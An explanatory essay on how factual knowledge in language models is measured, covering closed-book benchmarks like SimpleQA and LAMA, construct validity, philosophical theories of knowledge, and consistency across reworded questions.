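# What it would mean for a language model to know a fact

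## How factual knowledge is tested, and what a construct is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large amount of human writing. People constantly ask these models factual questions, and developers publish scores for how often the answers are correct. Whether such a score measures what the model knows, as many readers assume, depends on what "knows" means for a language model, which isn't obvious even for a single fact.

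The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A tester can test a model on this fact by asking where Oasis played their first gig, or by asking which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses these questions to illustrate a familiar failure, in which the model can answer the first question but not the second.

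One could say that model knows the fact, since it named the club without help and a blind guess would be unlikely to produce the Boardwalk. But one could also say it doesn't, since a person who knew where Oasis first played could normally answer the other question too. The score of 50% doesn't settle it, because a model that knew one fact perfectly and had never encountered another would also get one answer right out of two.

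### From training text to an answer

During training, the model predicts at every point in a text which token comes next (a token is a word or a fragment of one). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the large collection of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step predictions:

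$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If the training text contains a sentence about Oasis and the Boardwalk, training adjusts the model's weights so that "Boardwalk" becomes more likely after the words before it. Whatever the model retains of the fact is stored in those weights, not in a list of facts that someone entered.

A fact can also reach the model through the prompt, the text that the user supplies. If the prompt includes an article about Oasis, the model only has to find the club's name in it. That tests reading, and so does a question that the model is allowed to look up with a search engine. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that models with access to tools score almost perfectly on their factual questions, and they recommend the test only for facts held in the weights. Closed-book question answering isolates those facts by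 giving the model no documents, search or other tools.

Models generate text by sampling, which affects what a right answer shows. The model assigns every possible next token a raw score $z_i$, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is a setting called temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. At $T=1$ the draws follow the model's own probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and looked at the most frequent answer. The more often it came up, the more likely it was to be right. A single draw can't show whether the model would give that answer 95 times in 100 or only 20.

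The other feature is thinking, which is text that a model generates as intermediate steps before its final answer. Some models do this by default, and others do it if the prompt tells them to work step by step. When thinking is on, the model may have recalled a correct answer or worked it out from other facts.

### A closed-book test, step by step

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that soon became an industry standard. Haas and colleagues at Google cut and corrected it to make SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 questions. That version is in current use. *Thomson* (2026), by the developers of one recent model, reports results on it.

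Testing factual knowledge starts with choosing facts. OpenAI's annotators had to choose facts that wouldn't change over time and that a web page supported. To make the test hard, each annotator saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered without seeing the first one's answer, and the question was kept only if the two matched. Wei and colleagues still estimate that around 3% of the items are faulty. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when some Colombian municipality was founded) and again favoured questions that leading models got wrong. A score of 50% on such a test therefore means that the model correctly answered half of a set of questions chosen for their difficulty, not that it knows half of all facts or half of any natural collection of them.

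Next, somebody writes one question for each fact, worded so that it has exactly one right answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" doesn't work, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so the question has to ask which city or which company. The writer works hard to make this one wording unambiguous, but doesn't check whether a different wording would get the same answer.

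The tester sends the question to the model and records the response. Calderon and colleagues care about stability, so they record eight responses at temperature 1 and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

Then comes grading, which a second language model does by comparing the response with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues defined three labels:

- *Correct*: the response fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
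- *Incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer anywhere, even with a hedge attached.
- *Not attempted*: the response doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either. "I don't know" is the plainest case.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. Haas and colleagues later tightened the grader's instructions. Numerical answers now have an acceptable range, and a response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. A response that gives the right answer but expresses uncertainty still counts as correct. This is sensible for grading answers, but it means that confident and uncertain answers get the same mark.

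Last, the tester averages. Write $c$ for the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and $a$ for the share that it attempted. Wei and colleagues report $c$, which they call overall correct, and $c/a$, correct given attempted. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, the F-score, which simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{1+a}$$

A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that attempts fewer than a quarter of the questions and gets 80% of those right, or 19% of the total, has nearly the same F-score, even though the answers it gives are much more reliable.

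The research group Epoch AI runs the test itself and, on its page Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, reports plain $c$ instead. In August 2026 it began adding an instruction to give a single best guess, because models differed so much in how readily they declined to answer. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The instruction makes the models easier to compare, but it also means that more lucky guesses count as successes.

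With or without that instruction, $c$ can be called single-wording accuracy, the share of facts the model gets right when asked about each in one wording.

### Where the one-sentence rule comes from

The inference from "completed this sentence correctly" to "knows this fact" goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), who in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* introduced a test named LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, born in, Florence), and stipulated that a model knows the fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___".

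For most of their facts, they wrote one template per relation by hand and inserted the subjects. They allowed only answers one token long. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and under the main measure, precision at one, it got credit only if it ranked the right word first. The strongest model they tried, BERT-large, scored 32.3% on the largest collection of facts. It had been trained to fill gaps rather than to predict the next token. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation scored 22.0%, so quite a few gaps can be filled without knowing anything about the subject.

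Individual items show how rough the rule is. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, second, with log probabilities that were identical to one decimal place. Under the rule, it doesn't know where Conti was born. It also missed the item on what an English bulldog is a subclass of, because it answered "dogs" and the key had "dog".

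Petroni and colleagues were aware of part of this. They found that other templates sometimes worked better, and argued that LAMA therefore gives a lower bound on what models know. This argument assumes that success in any one wording is enough for knowledge. If knowing also requires the right answer in the other wordings, a score from one template can also be too high. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) list many later studies that follow what they call the LAMA protocol, and point out that it requires only one successful wording. Their example is a model that completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin, but says Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany".

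Like LAMA, SimpleQA Verified tests each fact with only one wording, though it uses real questions instead of templates and allows free-form answers instead of single tokens.

### Constructs and the networks around them

Petroni and colleagues defined knowing a fact operationally, as passing the test. Such definitions are clear and sometimes sufficient. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained why psychologists are usually unwilling to settle for them. For example, a researcher can define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate. But a researcher who uses "hunger" to mean the body's need for food won't accept that definition, because an animal that has been running needs more food than one that has been asleep, even if both last ate at the same time.

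Knowledge in the richer sense is a construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from performance on tests. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it claims to measure. Researchers can't check this against a single correct answer key, because if a perfect measure of the construct existed, nobody would need the test.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct by the laws in which it occurs. They called the set of laws a nomological network (from the Greek *nomos*, law). The laws relate the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of them must involve something observable, or the network can't be tested. The laws may be probabilistic.

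They worked through an invented example. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. The researcher then finds that scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Only the anxiety interpretation predicts this pattern, and no single correlation would be enough to establish it.

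Researchers can also use the network to correct the measure they started with. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, then found that its readings fit melting points and gas pressures far more regularly than touch did. Now nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Closed-book questions may be a similar starting point for measuring knowledge, reasonable to begin with but open to correction.

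This works only if researchers state the network openly. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid convinces the first that it isn't. The Oasis case is similar. The model that names the club knows the fact if knowing means completing one sentence, but the same pair of answers counts against it if knowing includes answering in reverse.

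### The case for networks in testing language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this to claims that language models can reason or have a theory of mind (an understanding of what others think). People interpret these terms as they would for a person and expect the model to have the related abilities too, but a benchmark score alone doesn't justify that expectation.

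Freiesleben weighs the network approach against two alternatives. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives a causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. In the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity concerns whether evidence supports how people interpret and use a score.

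He objects to the causal account because, he argues, nobody can yet show that reasoning exists inside a model and causes its scores. Research into models' internal workings has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, including some involving particular places such as Paris. (This objection looks weaker for factual knowledge, since a fact about Paris is about as narrow as those mechanisms.) The inferential account has weaker requirements, but he thinks it explains too little about what the test measures.

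Freiesleben proposes that researchers first write down the network, then build tests for the individual tasks in it, then check whether scores across many models correlate as the network predicts, including where it predicts no correlation. Finally, they deal with the mismatches. This is hard because a mismatch may mean a bad test or a bad theory, and the data don't show which. He would suspect the test first because benchmark design is so young.

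Borsboom objects that few terms in psychology, if any, can be defined by their relations alone, and that correlations never amount to a cause. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks of relations were sparse because it is difficult to test the same people on many things, whereas it is easy to run one more test on the same model. He grants that a good fit doesn't prove a cause, but says it is what we would expect to see if there were a cause, and that even without one it gives people some reason to keep using the term. His argument is conceptual, and he collects no scores of his own.

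To place reasoning in relation to other abilities, Freiesleben borrows a theory of human cognition that also covers working memory, processing speed and much else, and concedes that the theory may not carry over to models. Knowledge of a single fact needs a much smaller network. A model that knows where Oasis played its first gig should name the Boardwalk however the question is phrased. Given the club, it should name the band that played its first gig there. If it also knows where the Boardwalk was, it should be able to say in which city Oasis first played. It should also give the same answer in French, in the middle of a conversation about something else, or after a user insists that the gig took place elsewhere.

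A tester can observe each of these. Psychologists usually look for such patterns across people, but here a tester can look across facts within one model and see whether the facts that pass one check tend to pass the others. Calderon and colleagues have already built a small piece of the network into their definition, under which a model knows a fact only if it answers four questions about it, two in each direction and each phrased differently. The list needs defending, because anyone who thinks a person can know a fact without seeing what follows from it will want to remove the question about the city.

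## What knowing a fact requires beyond a correct answer

A person can answer a question correctly without knowing the answer. Someone who has never heard of Dante might correctly guess that he was born in Florence, but few philosophers would say that this person knew it. Philosophers disagree about what the guesser lacks. The disagreement matters for testing, because testers should use further questions to check for whatever the guesser lacks.

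A language model's lucky answers are often less random than that. Suppose a model answers "Florence" whenever it is asked where a medieval Italian poet was born. It would be right about Dante but wrong about Petrarch, who was born in Arezzo. The LAMA baseline that ignored the subject got its right answers in roughly this way. Asking only about Dante wouldn't show whether a model had learned something about him or was using this shortcut.

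### Five accounts of knowledge

Crispin Sartwell sets the weakest requirement for knowledge. In *Knowledge Is Merely True Belief* (1991), he argued that anyone who believes something true knows it, and that justification is only a means of getting to true beliefs. He doesn't count a lucky guess as knowledge because a guess isn't a belief. Believing something, for him, involves being committed to it and having a place for it among one's other beliefs. So the blind guesser doesn't know where Dante was born. But if the model with the Florence shortcut gives the same answer every time, and nothing else it holds conflicts with that answer, Sartwell seems bound to say that it knows, which many people will find too generous.

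The traditional remedy, which goes back to Plato, is to require a good reason as well, so that knowledge is justified true belief. The Florence shortcut fails this test, because being an Italian poet is a poor reason to think that somebody came from Florence. But in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be justified and still be true only by luck. In his example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too, so his justified belief is true by accident.

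A case like this could also arise for a model. Suppose a respected music encyclopedia mistakenly prints another band's history under "Oasis", and that band also played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model that learned the answer from that page had an excellent source but is right by coincidence. In ordinary cases, it's less clear what would count as justification for a model. It might be the quality of the training text or the reasons the model gives when a user asks for them. But a model can write a fluent defence of nearly any answer, and the defence may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

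Robert Nozick dropped justification. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he required a true belief to track the truth, meaning that it would have varied with the facts. Write $Bp$ for "the subject believes $p$" and $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$ for "if the first were so, the second would be so". His two extra conditions are then

$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg Bp \qquad\text{and}\qquad p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; Bp$$

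The Florence shortcut fails the condition on the left, because the model would still have answered "Florence" if Dante had been born in Siena. A model that learned the fact from biographies of Dante probably passes, because the biographies would then have given Siena as his birthplace, and training would have made "Siena" the likely answer. The condition on the right requires the subject to still believe the truth if circumstances were slightly different.

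Nozick also held fixed the method of forming the belief. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she believes it from seeing him. It isn't obvious what counts as the same method for a model. A model might use the same method for two wordings of one question but a different method for a reversed question, which gives the entity that came second in the training text and asks for the one that came first.

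Virtue epistemologists look at the knower's abilities. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. If one gust blows a good shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target but the archer deserves no credit. Knowledge, for Sosa, is belief that is true because of the believer's competence, and a habit of saying "Florence" isn't a competence at finding birthplaces. Linda Zagzebski held in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue, which include being motivated by a concern for truth. A model could know a fact on Sosa's account, but a system without motives could never know anything on Zagzebski's.

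Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that the search for extra ingredients was a mistake, because nobody can analyse knowledge into belief plus something else. He treats knowledge as a basic mental state that a person can have only towards truths. He still thinks that someone who could easily have been wrong in a similar case doesn't know, so the model's mistake about Petrarch counts against its knowledge of Dante. A concept with no definition can still have many testable connections to other things, so Williamson's view fits well with Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks.

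### Turning the definitions into tests

Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge so that researchers could apply them to language models. Their five differ slightly from the ones above. They credit justified true belief to Nozick, so his own tracking account is missing, and they include a practical definition drawn from J. L. Austin.

The true-belief definition requires the model to assert the fact and also to accept what follows from it. Justified true belief also requires grounds, which a tester might look for in the model's stated reasons or in the training text behind the answer. The virtue definition depends on what caused the answer, so testing it means examining the model's internal workings. The definition based on Williamson's account requires the model to have something like a store of known facts that includes this one. This differs from Williamson's own view,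 in which knowing is a state of the whole subject. A model satisfies the definition from Austin by getting things right where the fact matters.

Of the five, the true-belief definition is the easiest to test with questions alone. It depends on closure, the requirement that whoever knows or believes something also knows or believes what follows from it. Fierro and colleagues judged that Llama-3, a model from Meta, failed closure because its output included both the claim that platypuses lay eggs and the claim that mammals don't. Under this definition, that failure means the model doesn't know that platypuses lay eggs.

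That verdict relies on the following argument:

- Platypuses are mammals.
- No mammal lays eggs.
- So platypuses don't lay eggs.

The conclusion contradicts what the model said about platypuses, but "mammals do not lay eggs" doesn't have to mean that no mammal does. It can be what linguists call a generic, a generalization that allows exceptions. People accept "birds fly", for example, while knowing that penguins don't. A zoologist could likewise say that mammals don't lay eggs and add that platypuses and echidnas do, without contradicting herself.

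Asking the model whether any mammal lays eggs would have settled whether its beliefs conflict. If it says yes and names the platypus, nothing is wrong with its beliefs. If it says no, it has contradicted itself, but the false belief is the one about mammals. A child who has read that platypuses lay eggs, and whose teacher said that no mammal does, has a contradiction to resolve, but it would be odd to conclude that the child never learned the fact about the platypus.

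A deeper problem with closure in its full form is that nobody satisfies it. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless. If Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, then Oasis first played at the Boardwalk or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Other consequences are interesting but too hard to work out. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a child can learn the rules without knowing the answer.

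Uncertainty also adds up across facts. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent facts should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. So it can be reasonable to believe each fact without believing that they are all true, even though that conclusion follows logically from the individual facts.

This problem can be fixed by counting only relevant consequences. Suppose the fact being tested is $p$, and the answer to a further question, $q$, follows from $p$ together with another fact, $r$. A wrong answer about $q$ should count against knowledge of $p$ only if the step to $q$ is short and obvious, the model gives the right answer about $r$ when asked separately, and $r$ alone isn't enough to get $q$. For Oasis, $p$ is that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, $r$ is that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, and $q$ is that the band's first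 gig was in Manchester. If a model gets $p$ and $r$ right but says the first gig was in London, that counts against its knowing $p$. If it doesn't know where the club was, a wrong answer about the city doesn't count. "Short and obvious" is vague, but a tester can set a limit in advance, such as one step.

Nozick would object even to this version. He and Fred Dretske both denied that someone who knows a fact always knows its obvious consequences. In Dretske's example, a visitor to a zoo sees some zebras and knows that they are zebras. It follows that they aren't mules that the zoo has cleverly painted, but the visitor hasn't checked for that and arguably doesn't know it. If the animals were painted mules, the visitor would still believe they weren't, so that belief doesn't track the truth. This is a serious argument against closure as a general law, but a much weaker one against the restricted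 test, because the best-known counterexamples involve elaborate deceptions that no sensible factual test would ask about. Such a test would ask ordinary questions, such as where Oasis played and which city the club was in.

### Whether a model can know anything

All this assumes that a model could know a fact at all. Fierro and colleagues surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists and found no consensus. Among the philosophers, 54% said that models don't know things and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. The other 35% of each group took neither side.

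In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) argue that language models are tools, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. They also argue that prediction isn't understanding. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red could predict the next colour without realising that a traffic light outside is producing them, and without any idea what would change the sequence.

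Goddu and colleagues were replying to *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023). Yildirim and Paul credit models with "instrumental" knowledge, which success at tasks demonstrates, and ask how it relates to "worldly" knowledge, which rests on a mental model of objects, places and agents and how they affect one another. Paul has since proposed a concept of "model knowledge" (2026). Goddu and colleagues object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what animals learn by seeing the effects of their own actions. They object more strongly to the idea that worldly knowledge could develop from predicting the next token.

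The best reply to the traffic-light argument is that we can't infer what a model learned just from how it was trained. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this mistake the redescription fallacy in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A system trained to predict tokens may do more than predict tokens, and we need experiments on the trained model to find out what else it does.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe one such experiment. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity as if a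 piece had changed colour, its predicted moves changed accordingly. In effect, the model had learned to track the board behind the lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are more like a grammar than like physics, so the experiment doesn't show that a model understands physical causes. It also doesn't address the claim by Goddu and colleagues that only agents can know things.

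Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of mental representation. They are more cautious about belief, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those in language models suggestive but inconclusive. The evidence that fits their case least well, which they report themselves, comes from other researchers, who have argued that the Othello model picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. If a model handles facts in the same way, what looks like one belief about Dante could be many separate associations, each of which works only in its own context. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that some of a model's representations may be extremely complex and sensitive to context.

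*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge to distinguish a heap from something more unified. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal cause is responsible for all the behaviour that the rule covers. Davies meant this to fall between looking up a rule that someone has written into the system and merely behaving in a way that happens to conform to the rule.

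A network that answers "Paris" to prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" could have memorised a separate response to each, or it could use one mechanism for all of them. These two kinds of network may give identical answers until a researcher edits them. Editing the shared mechanism changes every answer about the tower's location, whereas editing one memorised response leaves the others unchanged.

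Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge. They represent a word differently in different contexts ("drinking coffee", "a cup of coffee"), so he saw nothing in common between the inputs that could trigger a shared mechanism. Budding answers that modern language models have similar internal representations for inputs with similar meanings, and that this similarity may be enough to trigger one. Her main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also answered Rome when the original prompt was paraphrased, and its answers about other things mostly didn't change.

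She lists the weaknesses of this evidence. GPT-J is an early model, and some edits failed to carry over or also changed unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that Meng and colleagues had located where the model stores the fact.

The strongest objection to Budding's proposal, which she mentions and sets aside, is that tacit knowledge may not count as knowledge. A speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule and use it only to form sentences, whereas someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can use that belief to plan a holiday, win a quiz or correct a friend. A shared cause behind several paraphrases is evidence of more than memorised responses, but not of such varied uses.

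Other sceptics think of models as libraries. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and develop it from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's description of models as a "cultural technology". A library passes on what people have written but has no beliefs about it. A sentence in a photocopied biography of Shakespeare is meaningful because someone meant something by the original, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences from a language model can inherit their meaning from human text in a similar way. On this view, a model can contain the fact of where Oasis first played, and a reader can get it out, but the model doesn't know it any more than the British Library does.

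Lederman and Mahowald's objection to the library view concerns invented names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and relate some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had ever used it for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. On the standard theory, a new name refers to someone because whoever introduced it intended it to, and on the library view the model has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could belong to the people who gave feedback in training, the developers, the user or the reader, and find problems with each. A defender of the library view could deny that "Marion Starlight"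 refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that reply, although it means rejecting what seems plain to most readers.

Interpretationism, an alternative associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is easy to use and yields accurate predictions in a wide range of situations. Suppose a model says, with no evidence, that a professor named Lu teaches at Harvard. If we can predict from this that the model will put Lu's office in Cambridge, it's useful to say that the model believes Lu teaches at Harvard. If the model's answers to further questions about Lu are wildly inconsistent, the hypothesis no longer helps predict what it will say, and an interpretationist rejects it. Interpretationists can tolerate some local inconsistency, as they do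 in people.

The main difficulty is that interpretationism is contested. Anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or a particular kind of inner structure, won't accept that a model believes something just because attributing the belief to it predicts its behavior well. People who reject interpretationism can still make and test these predictions. For example, someone who thinks models only store information, as libraries do, can use the predictions to test how reliably a model retrieves it.

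### Four predictions

A model that fails any of these tests may lack the competence being tested, or it may have the competence and fail because something unrelated got in the way. Millière and Buckner use cognitive scientists' distinction between competence and performance, which also covers systems that answer correctly without the underlying competence, as with the Florence shortcut. So it's worth stating what each prediction assumes and when a failure wouldn't be evidence that the model lacks the competence.

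The best-supported prediction is that a model that knows a fact will still answer correctly when the question is reworded. All five accounts treat what a person knows as a proposition, not a sentence, and equivalent questions are about the same proposition. Nozick's condition that the subject would still believe the truth in slightly different circumstances also supports the prediction, since a small change of phrasing is a very slight difference. So does the idea of tacit knowledge, in which a single cause underlies the answers to all the paraphrases. The prediction doesn't apply when the new wording requires extra knowledge. Someone can know that Eminem grew up in Detroit but not know where Marshall Mathers grew up, because they don't know that these are the same man. It also doesn't apply if the new question is ambiguous and the old one wasn't.

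Reversing a fact raises separate questions about recognition and recall. "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk is where Oasis played its first gig" state the same fact. A model that accepts the first should recognise the second as true, and no account gives a reason to deny this. Requiring the model to recall "Oasis" when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk takes a further premise, that a knower can retrieve a fact starting from either of its two entities. None of the five accounts includes that premise. It's a reasonable expectation about how knowledge normally works in people, and Calderon and colleagues build it into their definition, but a philosopher could reject it without giving up anything important.

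The ability that philosophers call systematicity doesn't fill this gap. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", but those sentences state different facts, and the second may be false even if the first is true. Systematicity concerns which sentences someone can understand, so it doesn't guarantee that they can recall a fact from its other end. The prediction also doesn't apply when the reversed question has many right answers. "Where was Dante born?" has one right answer, but "Who was born in Florence?" has many, so a model that names Machiavelli hasn't shown ignorance about Dante.

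The inference requirement rests on restricted closure. The true-belief definition that Fierro and colleagues use requires this principle, and so do many defenders of justified true belief, who think a good reason for believing something is usually also a good reason for believing its obvious consequences. Williamson holds that people can come to know more by competently deducing it from what they know, and a virtue epistemologist can treat such deduction as another exercise of competence. Nozick is the exception, since he rejects closure. The premise is also weaker than it seems, because people often know two things without having put them together. A wrong answer is better evidence that the model lacks knowledge than a missing one, provided the question itself brings the two facts together and the model can answer questions about each separately.

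The stability requirement comes from thinking of knowledge as a lasting state. People go on knowing where Dante was born while they are asleep or talking about football. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares true opinions to statues that run away unless someone ties them down, and says that knowledge is worth more because it stays. In Williamson's modern version, a burglar searches a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only believed it because someone wrongly told him the diamond was under the bed, he might have given up after looking there. Sartwell has less reason to require stability, because on his view a true belief that someone drops tomorrow can still be knowledge today. Interpretationists expect some stability, since a belief that came and went with every change of topic would be of little use for predicting what someone does.

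If a user only asks "Are you sure?", or insists without evidence that Oasis first played somewhere else, a model that knows the answer has no reason to change it. If the user presents a document that looks reliable, changing the answer may be reasonable, even if the document turns out to be wrong. A person can lose knowledge this way even if they weren't guessing before. Giving a different venue in a short story about an imaginary Oasis doesn't show that a model is ignorant of the real one, and neither does failing to answer correctly in a language it can barely use.

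| Prediction | Premise | Who accepts the premise | Where it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording: the same answer in equivalent wordings | Knowledge is of a proposition, not a sentence | All five accounts | The new wording is ambiguous or needs extra knowledge, such as another name |
| Reversal: the right answer from the other entity | Both directions state one fact, and a knower can recall it from either end | All five for recognition; none requires recall | The reversed question has many right answers |
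| Inference: right answers to what follows | Closure, limited to relevant consequences | Williamson, many defenders of justified true belief, and the true-belief test; Nozick rejects it as a general rule | The other fact is missing, the chain is long, or a generalisation allows exceptions |
| Stability: the same answer across languages, contexts and challenges | Knowledge is a lasting state | Nozick and Williamson; interpretationists, for belief; Sartwell only weakly | The user offers real evidence, the setting is fictional, or the model barely handles the language |

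## The same answer to reworded questions

A model is consistent under rewording if it gives the same answer to questions that ask for the same thing. Consistency is separate from accuracy, and knowing a fact requires both. For example, a model that says Oasis played its first gig at the Haçienda, however anyone phrases the question, is consistent but wrong.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured consistency and accuracy separately with an early test called ParaRel. They used facts like those in LAMA and wrote 328 fill-in-the-gap templates for 38 relations, so a model had to complete both "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". For each fact, they compared every pair of templates and recorded how often the model chose the same answer. BERT-large gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs.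 It was right on 48.1% of facts with LAMA's own template, but right with every template on only 29.5%. A baseline that ignored the subject, like the one for LAMA, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, argue that consistency is only desirable for right answers. When a model has learned nothing about a question, it spreads its probability over many candidates, so they expect its wrong answers to vary. They put each answer back to the model in 20 multiple-choice questions with different wrong options, and counted how often the model picked it again. Across 26 models, the larger ones were more consistent even when they were wrong. One possible reason is that larger models have picked up more false beliefs from their training text, where smaller ones are just guessing. How consistently a model repeats a wrong answer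 is then some evidence of whether it has a false belief or no belief on the matter.

### Scoring several wordings at once

Suppose a tester asks about $N$ facts in $m$ wordings each. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers wording $j$ of fact $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with $j=1$ for the benchmark's original wording. Then

$$\text{single-wording}=\frac1N\sum_i y_{i1}\qquad \text{any-wording}=\frac1N\sum_i \max_j y_{ij}\qquad \text{all-wordings}=\frac1N\sum_i \min_j y_{ij}$$

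Any-wording accuracy is the share of facts the model gets right in at least one wording, and all-wordings accuracy is the share it gets right in every wording. Single-wording accuracy falls between the two or equals one of them. A fourth score averages accuracy over all facts and wordings.

The mismatch rate uses the grader's labels. Write $\ell_{i1}$ for the label on the original wording of fact $i$, and $\hat\ell_i$ for the most common label across its wordings (the majority vote). The mismatch rate is the share of facts for which they differ:

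$$\text{mismatch}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[\ell_{i1}\neq\hat\ell_i]$$

Suppose two models are asked about 100 facts in five wordings each. The steady model gets 60 facts right in every wording and the other 40 wrong in every wording. The patchy model gets every fact right in three of the five wordings. Both average 60%, and both would score about 60% on a benchmark with one wording per fact, provided its wordings were no easier or harder for the patchy model than the others. But all-wordings accuracy is 60% for the steady model and 0% for the patchy one, and any-wording accuracy is 60% for the steady model and 100% for the patchy one. The patchy model's majority vote is always right, so its mismatch rate is about 40%. The steady model's mismatch rate is zero, as long as all its failures get the same label.

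Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, express the same contrast as a probability. If $\theta_i$ is the share of wordings of problem $i$ that the model gets right, the chance that two randomly drawn wordings are both right or both wrong is

$$P_C=\mathbb E[\theta_i^2+(1-\theta_i)^2]=1-2\,\mathbb E[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]$$

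This is 1 for the steady model and 0.52 for the patchy one. The term $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)$ is the variance in correctness within one problem. Both models have the same total variance, $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The steady model's variance comes entirely from differences between facts, and the patchy model's comes entirely from differences between wordings of the same fact.

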